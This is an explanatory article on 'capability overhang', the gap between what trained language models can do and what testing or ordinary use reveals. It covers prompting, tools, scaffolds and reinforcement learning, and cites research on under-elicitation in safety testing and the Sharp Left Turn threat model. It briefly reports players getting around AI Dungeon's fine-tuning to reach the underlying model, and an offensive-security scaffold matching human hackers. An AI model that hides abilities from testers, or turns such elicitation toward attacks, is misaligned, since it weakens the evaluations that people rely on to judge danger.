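# Capability overhang: abilities that trained AI models have before anyone draws them out

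## What "capability overhang" means and who uses the phrase

Capability overhang is the gap between what a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model could do and what anyone has so far seen it do. "Could do" covers both the best ways of using the model known today and ways nobody has found yet. The phrase is used mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It came into wide use in late 2022, largely through Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The gap matters most to people who use test results to judge whether a model is dangerous, because the results may understate the danger if the model can do more than its testers have seen. In January 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used the phrase differently, to mean that most customers do less with AI products than the products allow.

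### Where unseen abilities come from

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer feeds it text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. A training program compares these predictions with the actual next fragment and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that fragment more probable. Researchers call the average error the loss. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage plausibly. Nobody writes a routine for addition or for Swahili proverbs into it. If it can add, that is because adding helped it predict text containing sums. The think tank CFG describes such models as grown rather than built. The people who made one have no blueprint that shows its abilities, so they have to infer them by testing the model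 or watching it in use.

A base model is awkward to use. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore do post-training, which is all the training that follows the creation of the base model. Part of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

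Fine-tuning can be very cheap. In March 2023 Clark described, in *Import AI 321*, an issue of his newsletter, how Stanford researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA, a model from Facebook, on instructions and answers generated with text-davinci-003, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI. The data cost about $500 and the fine-tuning about $100. In a blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, beat the OpenAI model 90 times and lost 89 times. Fine-tuning on that scale is too little to teach a model English, so most of what Alpaca showed must have been in LLaMA already. But some of it may have come from the fine-tuning, since Clark suspected that Alpaca did well because it had learned to imitate a far more expensive system. There is no sharp line between training that draws out an ability and training that adds one. Developers have since relied much more heavily on post-training. The AI news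 site Transformer, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported in 2025 that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

Elicitation is any method of getting a trained model to show an ability. Methods include a better-worded prompt, a tool such as a calculator or web browser, light fine-tuning, and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns at a problem. A test score therefore measures how a model performs with one particular setup. A high score on a sound test is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks it or that the setup failed to bring it out.

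*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that Clark co-wrote, sets out what developers can and can't forecast. Loss falls smoothly as a developer increases computing power, data and parameters in proportion. It follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the fit is good enough over several orders of magnitude for a company to calculate what a given improvement will cost. Particular abilities don't follow this curve. OpenAI's GPT-3 got less than 1% of three-digit additions right in every version below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% in every version below 6 billion parameters on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, and 60% at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where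 seasonal averages are easier to forecast than any one day. A single task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly.

Three-digit addition is an old example, but forecasts of particular abilities still go badly wrong. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Betting markets had expected a proof in 2035, according to *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about the use of AI.

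The jumps in addition and exam scores are between models of different sizes. Ganguli and colleagues also make a point about single finished models, which bears more directly on the overhang. Because people can type anything into a language model, a whole area of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to supply the input that calls for it. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for the purpose. Players discovered that with the right inputs they could reach the general model behind the game and get it to discuss any topic they liked.

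### From the idea to the phrase

Researchers described the idea before the phrase was in use. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, studied GPT-3, which people usually prompted with a few worked examples of a task before the real question. They found that a prompt with no examples could work significantly better. They concluded that the examples had been helping the model locate a task it had already learned, not really teaching it anything. They also warned that the usual ways of prompting might fail to probe what such models could do.

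The phrase itself was in use by August 2022, when Vika, Varma and colleagues posted *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They examined a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the methods that had kept it safe stop working. A capability overhang could cause this, they suggested, if many of the system's skills improved steadily but a single missing skill held them all back until some input made them far more effective at once. They compared this to prompting, where the right situation reveals abilities the trained model already has. Their idea is narrower than the one that caught on, because it requires a single missing skill and a sudden improvement.

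Clark (2022), in *Import AI 310*, published on 28 November, used the phrase in a more ordinary sense, for people's ignorance of what existing models can do. He was discussing the researcher Jason Wei's list of 137 "emergent" abilities, such as arithmetic, word unscrambling and conceptual physics, at which small models had failed and larger ones had abruptly improved. Clark took the list as a sign that "today's models are far more capable than we think", and called the techniques for exploring them very juvenile. Above the item, he wrote that the overhang keeps growing everywhere one looks, as if his readers already knew the term, so he probably did more to spread the phrase than to invent it. In December, his words reached general readers through press coverage of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two days after the issue came out.

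Clark's reasoning has a gap, because the fact that a large model can add and a small one can't doesn't show that either has undiscovered abilities. His next remark can fill that gap. People knew about these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, so there were presumably others that nobody had thought to test for. This argument needs no theory of emergence, and that theory is disputed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a review of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of an ability. It objects that in the wider scientific literature the word means at least a reorganisation of the system, which neither a sudden jump nor an observer's surprise can establish.

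In March 2023, the week OpenAI announced GPT-4, Clark wrote that the model had a capability overhang, just as GPT-3 had, because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what they had released. In the same issue, which also covered Alpaca, he called the uses on show "the comparatively dumb ones" and said better ones would emerge over months and years through "a process of collective discovery". He added that if nobody knew the full range of the model's abilities, nobody knew the full range of plausible misuses or harms either. In *Import AI 438*, published in December, Clark (2025) applied the phrase to hacking, after a scaffold called ARTEMIS had brought existing models up to the level of security professionals.

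### Hardware overhang

The word "overhang" very likely came from an older term in AI forecasting, "hardware overhang." *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, uses it for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software is written. The first such system would soon be followed by many more, since people could run them on existing machines. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, emphasizes that earlier algorithms used the machines inefficiently and that a better one needs only a small fraction of them.

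*Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the same site, gives an example from chess. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Today's Stockfish program reaches the same playing strength on a 486 processor, an ordinary computer chip from 1994. Ordinary computers were therefore powerful enough for championship chess three years before Deep Blue won, but nobody had written the program. Chess programs that use neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware, so the size of the effect depends on the kind of algorithm. A hardware overhang is unused computing power, and the ability doesn't exist until somebody writes a program that has it, whereas a capability overhang is an ability that an existing model already has.

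### The usage gap

In his December 2025 newsletter, Clark described the phenomenon without calling it an overhang. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a simulation of predators and prey, and in about five minutes it produced something that had once taken him several weeks. He thought most people never see this because they lack the time and curiosity to look for it, and instead ask chatbots questions such as how to keep a turkey moist. He expected that by summer 2026 many people who worked with the leading systems would feel they were living in a parallel world.

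Four weeks later OpenAI applied the term "capability overhang", which Clark had reserved for undiscovered abilities, to this usage gap. It published three different definitions in four days. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), dated 18 January, defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report released on 21 January, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), published alongside the report, defines it as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. George Osborne, a former British chancellor, runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with governments.

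Only Osborne's version matches what OpenAI measured. A ChatGPT model generates reasoning tokens, fragments of intermediate text, before it answers a hard request. OpenAI counted these tokens as a sign of how demanding each person's use was. It looked only at subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, so that everyone compared had the same access. The user at the 95th percentile consumed seven times as many reasoning tokens in total as the median user and almost three times as many per message, so heavy users presumably send more messages as well. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times the typical subscriber's total.

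OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy, because it doesn't capture the most the tools can do, and argues that the real gap is larger. But the sevenfold figure only compares some customers with others, and neither group's use shows the tools' upper limit. If every subscriber doubled their use tomorrow, typical users would presumably be closer to that limit, but the ratio would still be seven.

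Critics questioned both OpenAI's motive for describing a gap and how it measured it. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), called OpenAI's talk of a "capability gap" (his wording) a way to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit. He noted that, by OpenAI's own figures, 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. Someone who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week won't necessarily think of something when the model improves; the chatbot may be the wrong product for them. The German technology site heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, pointed out that the warning also serves as advertising, that OpenAI can't see what people do with its competitors' models, and that token counts don't measure productivity. It also suggested that the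 19% of active Enterprise users who, according to OpenAI, had never used data analysis may have no data to analyse.

OpenAI has a stake in the question but could still be right, and it has some evidence on productivity. In a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, those who used the more advanced features reported saving more time. But this correlation would also appear if some jobs suit AI better than others. The published figures fit both Evans's explanation of low use and OpenAI's. Neither Evans nor OpenAI doubts that the models can do more than most people ask of them, which is the point that matters for a capability overhang.

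Mollick doesn't sell AI models, though he has a book to promote, and he uses the phrase much as OpenAI does. In September 2026, he defined it in *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) as the gap between what the models can do and what almost anyone does with them. By the end of November, he was describing the same problem inside companies, where he said a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive while the organisation around them struggled to adapt. He blamed much of this on the products, which serve one person at a time.

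### Three test cases

The three can be told apart by what is missing and who could supply it. For example, a model may get a problem wrong when asked for the answer immediately, but right when told to reason first, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Before anyone had tried that instruction, this was a capability overhang, because the model had the ability but nobody had discovered the method for drawing it out. Once the method is common knowledge, a person who still doesn't use it is an example of the usage gap. The same case can therefore move from one category to the other because people have learned something, even though the model hasn't changed.

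If an office worker pays for a working data-analysis tool but never opens it, there is a usage gap only if the tool would help her. Nobody would learn anything new about the model if she opened it tomorrow. Chips that sit idle until someone develops a better algorithm are a hardware overhang, which prompting can't close because there is no model yet to prompt.

Real examples can be hard to classify. Mollick writes that he did not know GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could operate Blender, complicated 3D-modelling software, until it did so unasked while making a trailer for his book. His story doesn't settle whether this was a capability overhang, which nobody knew about, or a usage gap of his own, which OpenAI's staff could have known about already. A Wall Street Journal columnist's newsletter, *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, mixes the two meanings. It describes a huge overhang of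 "undiscovered abilities" and explains this as the difference between what AI can do and what most people do with it, which is OpenAI's meaning. But its example fits Clark's meaning: a method of getting Claude Code to finish whole programs without human help, which users had only recently discovered. A safety tester could include the office worker's data-analysis tool in next week's test, but could not have tested the Claude Code method before somebody found it.

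## How prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning raise performance

Most methods for getting more out of a trained model work around a particular weakness in how it produces text. The simplest methods change only the prompt.

### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word or part of a word it writes. If it has to answer a five-step word problem immediately, it must fit all five steps into the calculation for the first few words. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out each intermediate result and use it to work out the next, so it can take the steps one at a time. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight solved problems before each question. Google's largest PaLM model got 17.9% of a set of school maths problems right when the examples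 showed only answers, and 56.9% when they also showed the reasoning. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised an OpenAI model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% on the same problems, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set. That sentence contains no mathematics, so the model must already have had what it needed to solve the extra problems.

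Tools can make up for a model's weak skills. A model that multiplies unreliably can write the problem as a request to a calculator program, and the software around the model inserts the result into the text. The model then only has to recognize that the question calls for multiplication and copy the numbers correctly. OpenAI did something similar for factual questions with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 6,200 demonstrations of people using a web browser. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that this fine-tuning used about 0.01% as much computing power as the original training.

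A scaffold lets the model act, see what happens and try again. One called Reflexion showed GPT-4 its last action and the outcome, had it explain how it could have done better, and included the explanation in the prompt for the next attempt. Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, saves code for useful actions and reuses it in code for more complicated ones. Some of the benefit comes from information that no single prompt could have contained, such as the error message from a program the model has just written.

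A model generates text partly at random, so sampling it repeatedly can produce different answers to the same question. If it solves a problem once in fifty attempts, most people who ask once will conclude that it can't. Someone who collects a hundred answers will probably have a correct one, but still has to pick it out. For code, a computer can run each candidate against tests. For mathematics, one option is to take the most common answer, which fails when a wrong answer comes up more often than the right one. Another is to fine-tune a second copy of the model as a verifier that scores the candidates. With a verifier choosing among 100 answers, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better on school maths than a 175-billion-parameter version fine-tuned to answer directly.

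Fine-tuning can make a rare behaviour the default. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, models wrote programming puzzles and attempted solutions, and a Python interpreter filtered out the solutions that failed. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the rest improved performance more than switching to the largest model, which had taken 22 times as much compute to train.

Developers have since built much of this into the models themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, names OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as systems that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave R1 one reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format. DeepSeek didn't grade the reasoning itself,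 but the model began to check and reconsider its own work. Models trained this way write a chain of thought without being asked, so Kojima's sentence is now mostly unnecessary for them. Models have also begun to use tools unasked, as GPT-6 Astra did with Blender in Mollick's example. People can therefore benefit from these methods without having heard of them.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a general-knowledge test may not be equally hard to get. Davidson and colleagues therefore compare methods by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the method, and a model without the method would need compute *C′* to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

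Their calculation for Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, compares it with GPT-3. Training the underlying model, GPT-J, took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the fine-tuning added about 10¹⁹, or roughly 0.1%. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, some 20 times as much as GPT-J, but Toolformer beat it on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Since 20 times the compute was not enough to match Toolformer, the gain on those tests exceeds 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though one of its tools was a translator, so the gain there is about 1.

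| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on several tests, less on others | none | up to 10 times higher |
| Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of test, about 1 on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times higher |
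| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | about 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on self-written puzzles | over 22 on a programming test | 0.04% | unchanged |

The costs in the last column matter a lot to a company serving millions of customers, but much less to someone who wants a model to do one thing once, because even 200 times the usual cost of an answer is tiny compared with the cost of training.

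These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from papers whose authors had an incentive to choose tests that made their methods look good. The Toolformer estimate compares models from different families, which also differ in design and training data. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting is probably too high, because Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, and later models showed smaller gains. The measure can also give meaningless results. For one combination of fine-tuning and voting on a hard maths test, a fitted curve gave a gain of 1.2 million, mostly because extra training compute barely raised the score.

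The gains from different methods can't simply be multiplied together. A calculator and a majority vote both correct slips in arithmetic, so whichever comes second has fewer slips left to correct. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns of this kind but had too little data to measure them. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to extend the estimates into a forecast and also found the data insufficient. The survey does support the claim that many cheap methods each improved performance on the right task as much as a severalfold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed that developers leave a safety buffer for improvements nobody has found yet.

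### Testing whether the ability was already there

A large compute-equivalent gain doesn't show whether a method uncovered an ability or added one. Kojima's prompt, "Let's think step by step", clearly uncovered an ability. A calculator adds an ability to the whole system, although the model may already have been able to recognize when to use one. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are harder to classify because they change the model itself, and a capability overhang includes only what the model could do before the change.

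One common test is to let the original model try each problem many times and see whether any attempt succeeds. If each attempt is independently right with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k. A model that is right 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. If training then makes it right most of the time, it is reasonable to say that the training made an existing ability reliable.

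But blind guessing also succeeds given enough tries. On a question with four options, a guesser has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which introduces a training method for reasoning, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its many-tries comparison. Questions with numerical answers can have the same problem. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them, and a base model "solved" every problem within 8,192 tries each.

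One way to measure reliability is to count only the problems that a model gets right in at least a chosen share of its attempts. Suppose one model is right half the time on every problem, and another is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both score 50% on a single try. If a problem counts as solved when either of two tries is right, the first model scores 75% and the second still scores 50%. If the model must instead be right in at least 80% of its attempts, the first scores zero and the second still scores 50%. Counting any success is useful for finding hidden abilities because it includes rare successes, while a reliability threshold is more useful to someone who has to depend on the model.

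### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

There is a mathematical reason to expect reinforcement learning mostly to amplify abilities a model already has. Developers often reward right answers while penalising the model for drifting away from its starting point. Li and Liu (2026) show in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that such training would ideally multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(*R*/*β*), where *R* is the reward and *β* the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the results to add up to one. An answer that started at exactly zero would therefore stay at zero. If a model is right 2% of the time, and training uses a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones and a penalty strength of 0.2, the right answers gain a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and end up with about 75% of the probability.

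In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when each model had one try at a problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the original was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. In one training run by the researchers, the single-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score at 256 tries fell. Training had apparently made the model favour approaches that usually worked over others that occasionally solved different problems.

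Lucky guesses don't easily explain this. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that the models could solve at all. For 24 of the 25 that the original model had solved, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. But the original model's advantage lies in problems that it solves very rarely, so it disappears under Dragoi and colleagues' threshold. On their five maths tasks, the original model solved an average of 15% of problems at least one time in five, against 23% after a standard form of reinforcement learning.

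Other researchers have found cases that look much more like a new ability. According to a summary in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), *ProRL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve on letter puzzles where the original had done badly. Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test with puzzles adapted from an old browser game, written in a programming notation they had invented so that no model could have seen it in training. A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, before going back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family of puzzles.

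At least 12,800 attempts were made and all of them failed, so the average success rate was very probably below 0.03%. Calling that a hidden ability stretches the term considerably. Sun and colleagues saw the same sudden jump with other models and other kinds of problem, but they say that easier problems or weaker training set-ups mostly produce sharpening.

The partial credit was necessary because the usual training algorithm compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts. If every attempt scores zero, none stands out and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They therefore took 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher model's worked solutions, applied reinforcement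 learning, and repeated the process. Over three rounds this raised the average score at 256 tries by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of that gain presumably came from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning stayed ahead of the original at every number of tries.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, challenge the sharpening result more directly, and without a teacher. The Harvard team trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at various points along the way. On school maths, scores rose whether the model had one try at each problem or 32. When they first fine-tuned the model on sample solutions, as developers normally do, reinforcement learning still raised the single-try score but lowered the score at 32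 tries. They conclude that the fine-tuning narrows the model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Yue and colleagues' maths experiments went straight from base model to reinforcement learning and still narrowed. Bansal and colleagues also tested only up to 32 tries, and many of the original models in the earlier study needed more than that to overtake their trained versions.

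Part of the disagreement is about how many failures it takes to show that an ability is missing. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, and so gets all five right about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time. They trained models only on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the whole problem closely followed the product of the success rates for its steps. Wang and colleagues count such a gain as a new ability because they consider a model unable to solve a problem if it fails 128 times. But at 0.24% per try, the untrained model would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 tries and a 92% chance in 1,024, a number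 of tries that Yue and colleagues also treat as realistic. The same training could therefore count as adding an ability if the test allows 128 tries and as uncovering one if it allows 1,024.

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so it could in principle produce almost anything. Li and Liu define elicitation as making more likely what a model can already reach within a stated budget of tries and computation, and creation as extending that reach. A claim that a model has or lacks an ability is therefore incomplete without the number of tries and amount of computation used to test it.

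Even after many attempts, a tester can wrongly rule out an ability if they test the model on the wrong problems. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but each failed all 9,600 attempts at combining them (64 tries on each of 150 test problems). Reinforcement learning did not help two of the models. This is in line with *Select and Improve* (2026), in which reinforcement learning extended an existing skill at combining steps but could not create one. The third model, Google's Gemma, went from solving none of the test problems to solving 48% on the first try. Qu traced this to the training data, where Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once before reinforcement learning began.

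## How large the gap is now

Clark thinks the gap is large, and in December 2025 he cited the ARTEMIS study as evidence. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI asked ten security professionals and several AI agents (models running inside a scaffold) to look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals found between 3 and 13 confirmed weaknesses each. In ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, a supervising model assigns tasks to as many assistants as it needs, and another component sorts their findings. ARTEMIS matched the professionals, and some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a human tester. Clark compared using a scaffold to managing a human team, pointed to similar results in science and mathematics, and concluded that today's systems are "under-elicited".

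The result shows that existing models could do professional work that few people had seen them do, but it is less useful for measuring the gap. Of the six other agents in the study, Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early because it follows a rigid plan, so all three found nothing. A refusal shows what a developer has trained a model to decline, but little about its skill. Measuring how much ARTEMIS added would require the same model's score in an ordinary scaffold that attempted the task.

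Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, measured the same model with and without a scaffold. They had stronger models write scaffolds for weaker ones, then ran the weaker models on four tests, with 3,900 questions in total, about what the characters in short scenarios know, believe and want. The model writing each scaffold could practise on 195 questions with answers. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 49% across the four tests when asked directly. With a scaffold, it averaged 76% over 57 runs and 91% in the best run, which used a scaffold written by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4, the larger model in the same family, scored 62% without a scaffold.

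But GPT-5.4-mini itself contributed little to the improvement. Many scaffolds contained ordinary code that answered questions without consulting the model. In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In another, they answered practically all of them and scored 88%, so that score measures what the builder could program after seeing some examples, not the small model's ability. GPT-5.4-mini's scores when it wrote its own scaffold are a fairer guide. They averaged 66% in one programming tool and 71% in another, a gain of 17 to 22 points without help from a stronger model.

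With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini improved by 26 points on average, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model that started at 76%, improved by 11. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from one of the four tests, and its score fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test. Qian and colleagues conclude that scaffolds recover abilities a model has but doesn't use reliably, so scaffolds help most where the model makes many avoidable mistakes. Some of this pattern arises because high scores leave less room for improvement, since a model that already scores 98% on a test can gain at most two points.

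### Why training may have narrowed it

Reinforcement learning over a huge number of attempts should find most of what a user could find by rewording a prompt, at least on the kinds of task the developer trains on and when the user spends about as much computation on each answer as the training did. If so, the gap may have stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, even though models have become much more capable. The success of reasoning models suggests that the gap was large before them and that training has since closed part of it.

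In 2025, when GPT-5 was current, some sceptics of a large gap guessed that spending far more on computation for each task, perhaps as much as a person's wages for the same work, might give a user the abilities of models 6 to 12 months in the future, though usually at an impractical price. They extrapolated from the modest returns on extra computation with existing methods, so their guess doesn't cover methods that use computation better.

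There may also be more left to find in messy work, such as running a business, where a program can't easily check the result and reinforcement learning has less to reward. The same sceptics proposed a rough limit. If a model can complete programming jobs that take an expert a day, one could cautiously assume that, with better elicitation, it could also do up to a day's worth of messier work, since programming is among the things developers train hardest. This gives a usable number, but it requires a way to compare the difficulty of a programming job with that of running a shop, and it fails if a model has an unusual talent in an area where nobody has trained or tested it.

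People who expect a large gap reply that companies put more effort into building the next model than into studying the current one. They expect people to know much better in three years how to use today's models, just as people now know much more about models from three years ago. So the fact that nobody can name the missing methods today is weak evidence that there are none. This is a good reason to expect some gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is, because the argument would be equally sound whether the undiscovered methods raised a test score by two points or by fifty.

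Both sides have appealed to experiments in which AI agents did badly. In AI Village, several agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals in public. In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop at Anthropic and made many poor decisions. Anthropic blamed many of them on a lack of scaffolding, such as better prompts and business tools. Claude seems to make fewer such errors in Claude Code, whose scaffold developers have worked on far more, and this supports Anthropic's explanation. But models may be worse at operating a web browser or a shop than at writing code, in which case the comparison reveals no hidden ability. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change the scaffold while keeping the model and task the same.

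### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran such an experiment on past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. They kept the model, hardware and time limit the same in each comparison. Their main model was GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights.

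The study first compared two ways of using a model. In the chat version, the model received a description of the problem and the data and had to reply with a complete program, which the software ran. If the program crashed, the model received the error message and tried again. In the other version, the model worked in a coding environment, where it could open files, run commands and test its ideas before settling on a solution. Moving from chat to the coding environment had by far the largest effect in the study, and even the weaker Gemma 4 benefited.

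More elaborate setups added little. The researchers tried four rules for choosing which earlier attempt, if any, the model should build on. No two rules differed on average by more than 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Without these rules, working through one continuous 24-hour session, the model won medals about 7 to 12 percentage points more often than under any of them. On a harder set of 14 competitions, the single session won medals 56% of the time, compared with 52% for three parallel sessions, 45% when the model was encouraged to delegate to assistants, and 33% for three sessions that could message one another.

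Brilliantov and colleagues also compared their simple agent with four published scaffolds. With GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5% of competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the others. They may have tuned their own agent more carefully, although they fixed bugs in the rival systems and tried several configurations. Their uncertainty ranges are also too wide to rule out modest gains from some of the additions. With Gemma 4, a smaller model, one elaborate scaffold did better on average, though not conclusively, so weaker models may still need the extra structure. A run of the simple agent cost about $12 in model use, compared with $2 for one of the rivals.

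They cite another study as evidence that scaffolds for software engineering have stopped helping, but it covers only one product in detail. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming agent, with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in real software. It found no significant improvement from the earliest release to the latest, while the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Each task is worth two percentage points, so a small improvement would be hard to detect. Successive releases also share most of their design, and the earliest could already run commands and edit files. The study therefore shows that months of updates to one scaffold brought little improvement, but scaffolds of different kinds could still differ greatly.

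### Whether stronger models have a smaller gap

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for different scaffolds. On SWE-bench, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The narrower range doesn't establish that the gap is closing, because it mixes two models and because scores closer to 100% have less room to differ. The lowest score in that range is from Opus 4, and the two higher ones are from Opus 4.5.

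Comparing failure rates allows for the second problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 46.4% of tasks with the best scaffold and 66.4% with the worst, so switching from the worst to the best removed 30% of the failures. Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8% and 77.6% with the two scaffolds, so the better one removed about 3% of the failures. One of those scaffolds was only around 100 lines of code, so Opus 4.5 evidently didn't need much help. Still, the best and worst of two scaffolds will usually differ less than the best and worst of six.

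The same survey reports very different results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents carry out practical tasks by typing commands into a computer. Among 20 models with results for at least three scaffolds, the median difference between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's own command-line agent and 80.2% in TongAgents. Both of the lower scores came from the model developers' own products, so people who rely on those products could be missing a good deal of what the models can do.

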